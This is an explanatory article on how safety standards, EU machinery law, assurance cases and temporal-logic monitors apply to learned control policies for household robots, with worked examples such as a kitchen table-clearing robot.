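# Verification and Interpretability Requirements for Robot Control Policies in Open-Ended Environments

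## What changes when a robot leaves the factory cell

A robot control policy is a function that maps a robot's sensor readings and assigned task to its next action. Verification requirements specify how a developer must show that the policy behaves acceptably. Interpretability requirements concern how well a person can determine why the policy acts as it does, from its structure, internal computation or records. Both have become more important as robots move into homes, onto roads and into clinics, because the established way to make robots safe relied largely on keeping people away from them.

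Robotics papers usually write a policy as π(A | o), a probability distribution over actions A given an observation o. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), the observation combines camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and the output is a "chunk" of several future actions. An engineer can write a policy by hand, as a conventional robot program, whereas a learned policy is a neural network whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples.

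Many of the newest learned policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network pretrained on web images and text and learn robot motions through further training. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) restricts the term to models that generate control commands directly, excluding those that only select from a set of ready-made skills. This distinction matters for verification because an engineer can check twenty ready-made skills one at a time, but there is no such list to check when a model generates the commands directly.

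A specification states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough to check a run against it. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification says that a robot's gripper must never move faster than 250 millimetres per second, and the developer proves that it never does. The robot passes verification, but it could still slowly carry a boiling kettle into a child's face, so the specification fails validation. Any safety claim also needs an operational domain, meaning the stated conditions (places, tasks, speeds, weather, users) that the claim covers.

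### One arm behind a fence

In one factory cell, an arm lifts metal castings off a conveyor and loads them into a milling machine. The engineer responsible first lists the hazards. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, groups them into types that include impact, crushing and trapping, parts flung from a failed gripper, and electric shock. The engineer then fences off the space the arm can reach and fits the gate with an interlock, or puts a laser scanner across the opening. Opening the gate triggers a protective stop, which brings the arm to rest before anyone can reach it. The arm stays at rest until someone closes the gate and presses a reset button outside.

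The arm can strike a person only if it is moving while the person is within its reach. The fence and the interlock prevent this whatever motion the policy commands, so the safety argument would still hold if an engineer replaced the program with a neural network or a random number generator. The argument does depend on the hardware. The fence has to contain a thrown casting, the arm has to stop in time, and the stop circuit has to be reliable enough, which machinery standards grade by "performance level". There is also an exception for the trained programmer, who sometimes has to stand inside the fence to teach the robot its task. The programmer then holds a portable control, and the arm is limited to a reduced speed.

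The main international standard for such installations is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO, 2025) covers the manufacture of the robot, which it treats as partly completed machinery. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the work of the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working cell. Its unit of assessment is the "robot application", which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the new edition with the 2011 edition and found that the list of tasks an integrator must consider had grown from 10 to 22, running from commissioning through software integration to disposal.

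Some cells have no fence, and the standard sets out ways for people to share a workspace with a robot. Under speed-and-separation monitoring, sensors track how far away a person is, and the robot slows or stops before the gap closes. The minimum gap calculation, now a binding part of the standard, accounts for the system's reaction time and the person's speed. For example, if a system needs half a second to detect someone and halt the arm, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. The gap must include that distance, plus the arm's own travel and an allowance for sensor error.

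Power-and-force limiting permits contact between robot and person but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. Hartmann and colleagues report limits for 29 regions of the body, with separate values for a body part that is trapped and one that can recoil. The integrator must measure the forces and pressures that the finished application produces.

Much like the fence, both methods cap the harm from a collision regardless of why the policy commanded the motion. But force limiting depends on what the gripper holds, because a push that a hand tolerates from a rounded plastic finger will drive a screwdriver through the hand. The 2025 edition therefore drops the term "collaborative robot". According to ISO, only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative.

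### Clearing a kitchen table

A household robot, an arm on a wheeled base controlled by a VLA, might be asked to clear a kitchen table that holds plates, a half-full glass, a bread knife, a weekly pill box and a child's drawing. ISO 10218 does not apply, because its scope excludes consumer products, medical uses, service robots, and any setting open to the public or to non-working adults. Other standards cover some of these uses, but the exclusions follow from assumptions in the safety argument for factory robots that do not hold in a kitchen.

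The most obvious of these premises is that the people near the robot are working adults whom an employer can train, since an industrial workplace keeps the public out. The people in a kitchen may include a toddler, a visitor who has never met the robot and perhaps a grandparent who cannot remember its instructions. Fencing them out would defeat the purpose, since they are the people who use the table. Separation monitoring would work little better, because in a kitchen three metres across, a required gap of a metre or more would keep the robot stopped for much of the evening. Contact limits remain usable in principle, but a standard written for working adults does not establish what contact is safe for a child's skull.

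The task is no longer fixed either. The integrator's assessment of a factory robot covers its task program, but a kitchen robot gets its task from a spoken request. "Clear the table" leaves open whether the drawing goes in the bin, whether the pill box should move at all, and what to do if someone is still eating. Some VLAs accept open-ended requests and live corrections, so the user can change the task halfway through. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that exhaustive specification, testing and offline validation become infeasible once tasks and contexts combine without limit. For example, a household with forty kinds of tabletop object can set out eight different kinds in about 77 million combinations, even ignoring where each one sits. Testing each combination once, at a minute per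 trial, would take about 146 years.

OSHA's manual describes an industrial robot's movement as predictable only if the items it works on and its surroundings stay constant. Learned policies are attractive because they can cope when these change, and Kadam and Parsa include models that have cleaned homes absent from their training data. They also review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Even when a robot grasps an unfamiliar object competently, the hazard may lie in how that object relates to something else. Kim and colleagues give the example of placing a soft toy on a stove, which is unsafe if the stove is hot but fine if it is cold. They make a similar point about handing over a knife, where a filter that checks only physical limits cannot detect the danger. The factory engineer could list such hazards because the castings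 and the milling machine were known in advance.

Stopping the robot is also a less dependable way to make it safe. A fixed arm has an obvious safe state, a condition it can hold without causing harm. It stands still, and brakes hold it in position if the power fails. The kitchen robot may receive a stop command while it is holding a pan of hot oil over the edge of the table or blocking the only way out of the room. Standing still then prolongs the danger, and a legged robot that loses power may fall over. *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) lists balance and falling among the hazards that fit neither the robot cell nor the driverless truck. Sharif co-founded a company that sells robot safety software and so has an interest in the argument, but the risk of falling is hard to dispute.

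Finally, the factory argument assumes that the system in use is the one the engineer assessed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 calls for checksums on safety settings, which are short numbers computed from the settings that reveal any later change, such as a new speed limit. A household policy may change every month. Kadam and Parsa describe a training method called RECAP, which improves a policy using demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and interventions by human experts. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. Few manufacturers would forgo such gains. But every retraining can also alter behaviour on tasks it was not meant to affect, and a checksum would reveal only that the weights had changed. Evidence gathered on last month's weights therefore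 applies to this month's only if someone shows that it carries over.

### How much rests on the policy

Limiting a household robot's mass, force and speed is a real safeguard, and it remains practical outside the factory more readily than a fence does. The 2025 standard already defines a class of small industrial robots, with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 250 millimetres per second, and sets less demanding requirements for their safety circuits. A kitchen robot built to similar limits would be unlikely to injure an adult by bumping into them, whatever its policy commanded.

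But it covers only harm from the robot's own energy. A weak arm can still put the toy on the stove, leave the knife within a toddler's reach or tip the pills into the wrong compartment, because the heat, the blade and the drug cause the harm. OSHA similarly warns that industrial robots with payloads as low as 3 kilograms can look harmless and still be used in very dangerous applications. For these harms, safety has to come from the policy's behaviour or from another component that can recognise the situation and intervene.

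*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) states that household assistants, self-driving vehicles and medical robots require more confidence in their policies than earlier robots did. Those policies therefore need to be more interpretable, more robust to uncertainty and more closely compliant with specifications. But the added complexity that made these uses possible has also made the policies harder to analyse. The survey cites three known weaknesses of deep networks: they are difficult to interpret, they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training, and small deliberate changes to their inputs can cause errors.

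This is a survey's opening argument, drawn from separate findings about neural networks, and nobody has measured the trade-off across a range of robots. The growth in size is better documented. RT-1, an influential forerunner of today's VLAs, had 35 million parameters (adjustable weights), while Kadam and Parsa put most recent models at 3 to 7 billion, roughly 85 to 200 times as many. Manganaris and colleagues suspect that the constraint may be fundamental, but this is less clear, because some designs split the policy into two networks. The first outputs the next subtask in words or draws a path for the gripper, and the second turns this into motion. A supervisor could then inspect at least one of the decisions, for example by reading "pick up the pill box" and objecting before the arm moved, although the second network would be no easier to analyse than before.

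### What each kind of evidence can establish

Tests show how a policy behaved in the cases someone tried. If those cases are a fair sample of the operational domain, the results can also be used to estimate how often the policy will fail. Testers can also search deliberately for failures, which is called falsification. A single broken glass refutes the claim that the robot never breaks one, but a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. Tests in real households also help with validation, since they can expose harms that nobody had thought to specify.

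Formal verification proves that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Manganaris and colleagues describe one family of techniques, model checking, which explores all possible executions of a simplified model and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a counterexample. The result is only as reliable as the model and the specification. Writing "the gripper stays below this speed" in mathematical form is feasible, but "the robot does not leave knives where children can reach them" would require a mathematical account of knives, reach and children as they appear in camera images.

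Runtime checks block or alter a robot's action just before it happens. They work without anyone having to understand the policy, which makes them the nearest equivalent of the factory interlock, and a well-designed check still applies after the policy changes. But a check can stop only what its designers have defined as unsafe and its sensors can detect. Kim and colleagues add that filters on physical motion rely on a reasonably accurate model of the robot's dynamics, which may not be available in an unstructured setting.

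An explanation describes why the policy acted as it did. Suppose the robot leaves the pill box alone in all fifty trials. Developers have some reason to expect the same behaviour in the next kitchen if the robot's internal computation shows that it responds to medicines, but very little if it responds to the colour blue, even though the test record is identical. An explanation does not stop an arm that is already moving, but it can help a developer judge how well test results will generalise and help an investigator after an accident, provided that it reflects the computation that produced the action.

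## How risk sets the evidence required

The evidence a developer needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. Machinery engineers have a standard procedure in which they rate the risk that a protective measure has to control, and the rating determines how reliable the measure must be. The procedure works well for interlocks and stop circuits, but it covers only part of what can go wrong with a learned policy. Standards committees and European legislators are now trying to cover more of the rest.

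### From a hazard to a performance level

The engineer first tries to design out each hazard on the list, for example by fitting a weaker motor. Where a hazard remains, the engineer adds a protective measure. If that measure depends on the control system, as a protective stop does, it is a safety function, and the standard ISO 13849-1 governs its design. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1 (July 2023)*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that engineers now have to define each safety function in detail, including the event that triggers it, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, and the performance level (PL) it must reach.

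The engineer finds that level with a "risk graph", which the compliance publisher Certifico reproduces. The engineer judges whether the injury would be slight (normally reversible) or serious (irreversible or fatal), whether people are near the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm under some conditions or scarcely at all. The eight combinations lead to five levels, from PL a to PL e.

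Each level corresponds to a range of rates of dangerous failure, which is a fault that stops the safety function from working, such as a relay that sticks closed. The fault injures someone only if that person needs the protection before anybody has noticed it. According to the component maker IDEC, a function at PL a fails dangerously once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation on average. Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024) give the limits for the other levels.

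| Level | Answers that lead to it | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval at the highest rate, running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| PL b | Slight injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| PL c | Slight injury, frequent exposure and little chance of avoidance; or serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
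| PL d | Serious injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| PL e | Serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of avoidance | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Designers calculate a stop circuit's rate of dangerous failure because measuring it by testing could take a thousand years. They use the circuit's structure, the average time before each channel fails dangerously, and the share of dangerous faults that the circuit detects by itself. For example, a single channel with an average of 100 years to dangerous failure has a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is enough for PL c but no higher. To reach PL e, the circuit needs two channels, either of which can stop the arm, and automatic checks that find a fault in one before the other fails too.

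### One arm, two grades

An arm that loads castings into a milling machine is strong enough to fracture a skull, so the injury would be serious. A trained technician enters the cell a few times a month to clear a jam, which counts as rare exposure. The technician knows how the arm moves and has room to step away, so avoidance is possible. These answers lead to PL c for the function that stops the arm.

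Suppose the same arm is mounted on a wheeled base in a kitchen, where a toddler plays nearby for most of its working time. The injury would be just as serious, but exposure is now frequent, and nobody can rely on a toddler to recognise the danger and move. The requirement rises to PL e although the arm has not changed, and the highest acceptable failure rate is 30 times lower.

The difference matters more across a whole product line. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 such robots and each works four hours a day, for a total of 146 million hours a year. About 440 robots a year would lose their stop function at the highest failure rate for PL c, compared with about 15 at the highest rate for PL e.

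The manufacturer could also lower the requirement by making the arm too weak to do more than bruise someone. The injury would then count as slight, and the required level would drop back to PL c even with the toddler constantly present. But a bread knife in the gripper would make the possible injury serious again, so the required level depends on what the policy picks up.

The graph leaves room for judgement, since two engineers can disagree about what counts as "seldom". Some standards avoid this by setting the level. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, for example, called for PL d unless a risk assessment supported a different level.

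### Harm with nothing broken

A performance level describes how often a safety function fails, expressed as an hourly rate. A learned policy can cause harm while every part of the robot works as its designers intended, and the hourly rate does not count such cases.

Suppose the electronics of the kitchen robot's stop function meet the target for PL e, but the function relies on a neural network to spot hands in the camera image. If the network misses one reach in a thousand and the toddler reaches into the arm's path ten times a day, the network will miss a hand about once every hundred days. With four hours of use a day, that is 2.5 × 10⁻³ misses per hour, or 25,000 times the highest failure rate allowed for PL e. These figures are invented, but even a much better detector would exceed the limit.

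The grade is even less applicable to the policy that clears the table. If the policy puts pills in the wrong compartment, there is no triggering event, no protective reaction and no safe state to reach, so an engineer has nothing to grade.

Learned components also fail differently from hardware such as relays. A relay wears out at a random moment, when the identical relay in the second channel will probably still work. A network that misses a small hand in a striped glove will tend to miss it again in similar scenes, and so will every other robot with the same weights. Two channels running the same network will both miss the hand, so the second channel brings little benefit.

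Engineers call a failure systematic when a design flaw causes it and only a design change can remove it. Conventional software has such failures too, and functional-safety standards deal with them mainly by controlling how programmers specify, write and review the code. That approach depends on a written description of what each part of the program should do, which nobody writes for the individual weights of a neural network.

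### Standards for machine learning in safety functions

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is the standards bodies' most direct treatment of this problem. As a technical report, it informs developers without imposing requirements. It acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. One exception is ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that deals with harm from the limits of a system's performance.

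According to ISO/IEC, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional-safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs to its outputs. The braking distance of an arm follows from its mass and speed, for example, but no equation connects the pixels of an image to the presence of a hand. A model that detects hands therefore depends on its training examples, and it will be wrong if they omit important cases. Adding data does not always help, because common examples can make the model less accurate on rare but real ones. Ten thousand more recordings of adults at a table, for instance, could make the robot worse at recognising a toddler.

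TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into three classes. In the first, developers can apply existing safety standards directly. In the second, those standards do not fully apply, but other methods can compensate. In the third, no adequate set of methods is known. The report roughly ranks risk by combining the class with how directly the AI affects a safety function. A small hand detector might reach the second class, but it is hard to see how a VLA with several billion weights could do so today.

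The report covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The last is the most promising for a kitchen robot, because the conventional part can keep its performance level whatever the network does. However, a conventional speed monitor cannot detect that the robot has misidentified an object, such as by mistaking a pill for a sweet.

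ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), which goes further by setting requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes its scope as unchanged from the original document's. Part 1 is to contain the requirements and Part 2 the guidance, and both entered the work programme on 6 May 2024. Part 3, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

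### When Europe requires an outside assessor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers powered assemblies that have at least one moving part and are built for a specific application, and it protects consumers as well as workers. It excludes road vehicles that have their own approval system, and household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. It does not define a household appliance, so it is unclear whether a wheeled arm that clears tables counts as one. If it does, the regulation would not cover the arm in a home but would cover the same design sold for use in a café.

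Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. The regulation lists the exceptions in an annex. Part B includes many saws and presses, which manufacturers may still assess themselves if they follow officially recognised standards that cover every relevant requirement. For products in Part A, a notified body, which is an independent assessor approved by a national authority, must always take part. It may examine a representative design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit.

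Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and are used for "ensuring safety functions". It also includes machinery with such systems built in. For that machinery, the assessor examines only the built-in system, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm. A certificate for an examined design is valid for at most five years.

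Whether a network needs outside assessment depends on the words "ensuring safety functions". A network that detects hands and triggers the stop clearly ensures a safety function. The VLA that determines where the robot puts the bread knife probably does not, because its purpose is to clear the table. The manufacturer could therefore assess the VLA without outside help, even though it can cause harm that the stop function cannot prevent.

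The regulation's general requirements still apply to the VLA. They state that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations", with no allowance for a small failure rate. They also require safety decisions to be recorded and planned actions to be communicated. The regulation defines a safety function as one that fulfils a protective measure, so a manufacturer who claims that the risk is low because the policy has learned to slow down near people is arguably treating the policy as a safety function, and an assessor is likely to say so.

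### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that continue to change after sale, which would exclude models whose weights are frozen after training, as most manufacturers do. Intertek (2025) argues that a frozen model still counts, because its behaviour was learned and it responds to patterns it has not met before. Intertek sells certification services, so it would gain from this broader reading. But Gowling WLG's *UK machinery legislation*, a law firm's analysis, similarly concludes that any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body.

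The legal text gives some support to each side. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), which explain the law's purpose, justify outside assessment by pointing to data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. Like a network that is still learning, a frozen one depends on data and is opaque. But the recitals also exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. Frozen weights cannot learn, though nobody programmed them in the ordinary sense. Other provisions fit the narrower reading better because they refer to a machine's "intended evolution" and its "learning phase".

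The broad reading seems closer to the law's purpose, since a badly trained detector will miss a hand whether or not it is still learning. The European Commission is preparing a guide that may address the question, but draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that it will not be binding. The expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, none of which covers AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running summary by a compliance-software firm, reports that in October the editors had not agreed on the chapter about those functions. Until they do, it is safer for a manufacturer to involve a notified body, even if the assessment adds unnecessary time and expense, because lacking a required assessment could keep the product off the market.

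### A defined task and any spoken request

One rule in the Machinery Regulation is especially awkward for general-purpose robots. A control system with self-evolving behaviour, designed for varying levels of autonomy, must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule applies to a frozen VLA only if the broad reading is correct.

Defining the movement space is fairly easy. A manufacturer can confine the robot to the kitchen and dining room and keep its gripper below a certain height, and a conventional controller can enforce both limits. The task is harder to define. If the manual describes it as "any household job that the user requests", almost nothing is excluded and the rule achieves little.

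Suppose instead that the manual lists twelve jobs. The rule is now clear, but the robot has to decide whether "get that down for me" is one of the twelve, which would probably require another learned model. If the manufacturer's safety argument relies on that model to refuse unsuitable requests, the model may itself be a learned safety function and need outside assessment.

A manufacturer could also define the task by its limits, for example by allowing the robot to move any object under two kilograms except blades, medicines and containers of hot liquid. Users could still make requests in their own words, and testers would have definite boundaries to test. The robot would still need reliable perception, for example to recognise a blade under a napkin. This approach is probably the most workable option, but the regulation neither endorses it nor rules it out.

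The recitals suggest that legislators had a more limited machine in mind. They describe advanced machinery as working on defined tasks in structured environments, with later machines expected to cope with unstructured places such as construction sites. Where current technology cannot meet an objective, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. Makers of general-purpose robots are likely to rely on that provision, which gives an assessor little basis for deciding whether they have come close enough.

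### AI duties move into machinery law

The EU's AI Act was due to impose a second set of requirements on high-risk AI in machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this plan. The EU adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety standards, notes in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

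The amendment moves the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness, and its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery-specific standards are available, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

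The Machinery Regulation therefore applies for about eighteen months before the detailed AI requirements have to be in place. From January 2027, a notified body will have to assess a self-evolving safety system largely against general requirements. Participants at the expert group's April meeting had already raised concerns that existing standards only partly cover the AI requirements.

The new requirements will cover AI that is a safety component or is itself the product, if the AI Act classes it as high-risk. The European Union also revised the Act's definition of a safety component. Under the revised definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people. According to the recitals, AI intended solely for automation or convenience does not fulfil a safety function, so a table-clearing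 policy seems to fail the first test. A policy that leaves a knife beside a toddler could still meet the second, provided that an authority accepts a bad decision by working software as a malfunction.

### Joining the evidence into a case

A performance level covers the stop circuit, and a certificate may cover the hand detector. Neither shows that the robot as a whole is safe enough for a kitchen. To show that, developers can write an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of driverless cars already use them.

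An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "the robot will not injure anyone by striking them while it clears tables in the homes described in its manual". The developer divides this into smaller claims, perhaps that an empty gripper cannot hit hard enough to injure, and that the arm always stops before contact when it is carrying something sharp. The developer then supports the first with force measurements and the second with detector trials and circuit calculations. This structure makes gaps easier to find. In this example, no evidence yet shows that the robot can tell when it is carrying something sharp.

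*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), usually called AMLAS, sets out a widely used method for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. Researchers at the University of York developed the method, which has six stages, each with a template argument for the developer to complete.

For the kitchen robot's hand detector, the developer starts the first stage with a safety requirement for the whole robot, "stop before touching a hand", and works out what the detector must contribute. In the second stage, the developer turns this into measurable requirements. These cover performance, such as how soon the detector must find a hand, and robustness, such as whether it must cope with gloves, dim light and very small hands. In the third stage, the developer shows that the data suit those requirements. A collection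 of images with no children's hands would fail at this stage, before anyone had trained a model.

The fourth stage covers training and the reasons for the choices made in it. In the fifth, people with some independence from the development team check the model against the requirements, using data the team did not train it on. The sixth stage installs the model in the robot and tests it there, because a slow camera or a greasy lens can make a detector fail even if it did well on stored images.

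AMLAS suits a component with a narrow task and known right answers. It covers supervised learning that finishes before deployment, so it fits a frozen hand detector well. It is harder to apply to a VLA, because there are many acceptable ways to clear a table and no complete list of unacceptable ones. The second stage would require a measurable version of "do not leave dangerous objects within a child's reach", and the remaining stages depend on that version.

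The people who write assurance cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe, and a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look convincing. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case had missed the relevant danger and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. The obvious remedy is an independent reviewer who looks for flaws, but the Machinery Regulation guarantees one only for products on its list.

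### When the model changes

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the kitchen robot's policy to fold laundry better. The requirements in the assurance case may still hold, because the homes and the hazards are the same, but the evidence from training, verification and integration was gathered on the old weights.

With conventional software, engineers can often trace which modules a change affects and retest only those. Retraining can alter weights throughout the network, so they cannot limit retesting in the same way. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification because a model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the developer tested. The test data also become less useful over time if developers choose each month's update by comparing candidates on the same verification set, because they will gradually favour models that happen to suit that set.

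The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that increases risk or creates a new hazard, and that calls for significant new protective measures. A planned monthly update would not qualify, but the original risk assessment must cover the updates that the manufacturer foresees. Although that assessment cannot evaluate weights that do not exist yet, it can specify what data an update may use, which tests it must pass and what would block its release. US regulators already approve plans of this kind for some medical devices. Where a notified body has certified a design, the manufacturer must also report any change that could affect its conformity and obtain further approval.

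This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep the hand detector and stop function separate from the policy, with their own weights and hardware. The policy could then change every month without invalidating the evidence for the detector, as long as the new policy did not move the arm faster or in ways that the detector's tests had not covered. Separation does not help with the pill box or the knife on the counter, where safety depends on the policy's decisions, so the manufacturer would have to renew the evidence for those hazards with every update.

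## Writing down what the robot must and must not do

A developer who renews the evidence with every update needs requirements that a program can check, because nobody can watch thousands of trial runs each month. Engineers have had a precise language for stating when things must or must not happen since the 1970s. Defining the objects and relationships in these requirements, such as a knife within a child's reach, is much harder, especially in a home, where they keep changing.

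### Rules about time

Temporal logic builds rules from simple statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the gripper is holding a glass". The words "and", "or" and "not" combine these statements, and other operators specify when they must be true. "Always" requires a statement to be true at every moment, as in "always, the gripper is below head height". "Eventually" requires it to be true at least once, as in "eventually, the table is clear". "Until" requires one statement to stay true up to the moment another becomes true. For example, once the robot has picked up a glass, its grasp must stay stable until it lets go.

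The operators can also be nested. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, stay out of the conference room while people are using it, and visit the break room at least once. "Repeatedly" becomes "always, eventually", because at every moment the robot must still have another visit to make.

A robot breaks an "always" rule at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo the breach. But a checker can find the rule "eventually, the table is clear" broken only when the run ends or a deadline passes, because until then the robot can still clear the table.

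A monitor is a program that applies a rule to a run. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) turns each rule into a monitor with a few states. For the glass, the monitor starts in a waiting state, moves to a holding state when the grasp begins, and returns to waiting after a clean release. If the glass slips first, the monitor enters a violation state. A standard monitor stays in that state permanently, so it records the first slip and misses any others. Huang and colleagues added a recovery condition that resets the monitor, which let them count repeated slips and measure how long each one lasted.

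Ten rule templates cover hazards such as collisions, unstable grasps, contamination and reaching into half-open drawers. Many templates refer to properties such as "fragile" or "microwavable" instead of naming objects. A catalogue assigns 60 properties to 262 kinds of object and fixture, so a rule about fragile things covers a new kind of vase once someone adds the vase to the catalogue.

### How close a run came to breaking a rule

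A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish a robot that slightly exceeds a speed limit from one that doubles it. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, works with measured quantities and can include time limits such as "within five seconds". It also gives each run a satisfaction margin, a number that is positive if the run meets the rule and negative if the run breaks it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 metres of a table. Closing at 0.05 metres has a higher margin than closing at 0.2 metres because it leaves more room for error.

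For a single condition, the margin is the gap between the measured value and the limit. When "and" joins two conditions, both must hold, so the calculation takes the smaller margin. When "or" joins them, one is enough, so it takes the larger. For "always", it takes the lowest margin over the run, and for "eventually", the highest.

A rule might require the robot's speed to stay at or below 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within 1 metre. The robot satisfies this rule if, at every moment, either the person is more than 1 metre away or the speed is within the limit. The margin is therefore the minimum over time of max(distance − 1, 0.25 − speed). The table shows this calculation for three samples from one run.

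| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance − 1 | 0.25 − speed | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The lowest value in the last column is −0.05, so the robot broke the rule. In the first sample it was moving at twice the limit, but nobody was close enough for the limit to apply. In the third it was 0.05 metres per second too fast with a person 0.8 metres away.

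The calculation is flawed because it compares metres with metres per second. If the engineer had recorded speed in kilometres per hour, the same run would have had a margin of −0.18. The verdict would be the same, because changing units never changes a number's sign, but the size of the margin would mean little, which matters when a developer uses margins to rank runs or train a policy.

Dividing each part by a scale in its own unit solves this problem. With scales of 1 metre and 0.25 metres per second, the margin becomes −0.2, which means the robot exceeded the speed limit by 20%. Choosing the scales is a safety judgement, because it determines how much extra distance is treated as equal to a given reduction in speed.

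Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SafeVLA-Bench*, where rules are measured in newtons, millimetres and degrees. For each rule they set a limit and a "severe" value, then scored a violation by how far it exceeded the limit, as a fraction of the gap between the two. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe value of 400, a knock of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores the maximum of 1. The severe values are simply twice the limits, and Fan and colleagues caution that equal scores do not imply equal harm.

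The result also depends on how often the monitor samples. In Fan and colleagues' tabletop tests, excessive force typically lasted a single control step, so a monitor that checked less often would have missed many instances.

### Why a home outgrows a fixed list

Nobody has written rules for a kitchen the way legislators have written rules for the road. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) describes how a household robot can cause harm even though each of its safety components works as designed. Its main cases are thought experiments, but they expose weaknesses that adding more rules would not remove.

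Suppose a user asks the robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot checks that its arm will not hit the pitcher, lifts the lamp, and drags the pitcher to the floor by the cord. It has obeyed the rule "never touch the pitcher". The requirement that matters is "do not damage the pitcher", but the robot can apply it to moving the lamp only if it notices that the cord is caught. An engineer could add a rule about cords, but that rule would not help in the next house, where the pitcher might be standing on a tablecloth that the robot has to pull.

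If the robot cannot see where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues recommend that it look from another angle or ask the user. They also suggest testing the robot twice with the same request and the same positions for lamp and pitcher, changing only whether the cord would pull the pitcher. This test can expose a robot that has merely learned to keep its arm away from glass, because it will behave the same way both times.

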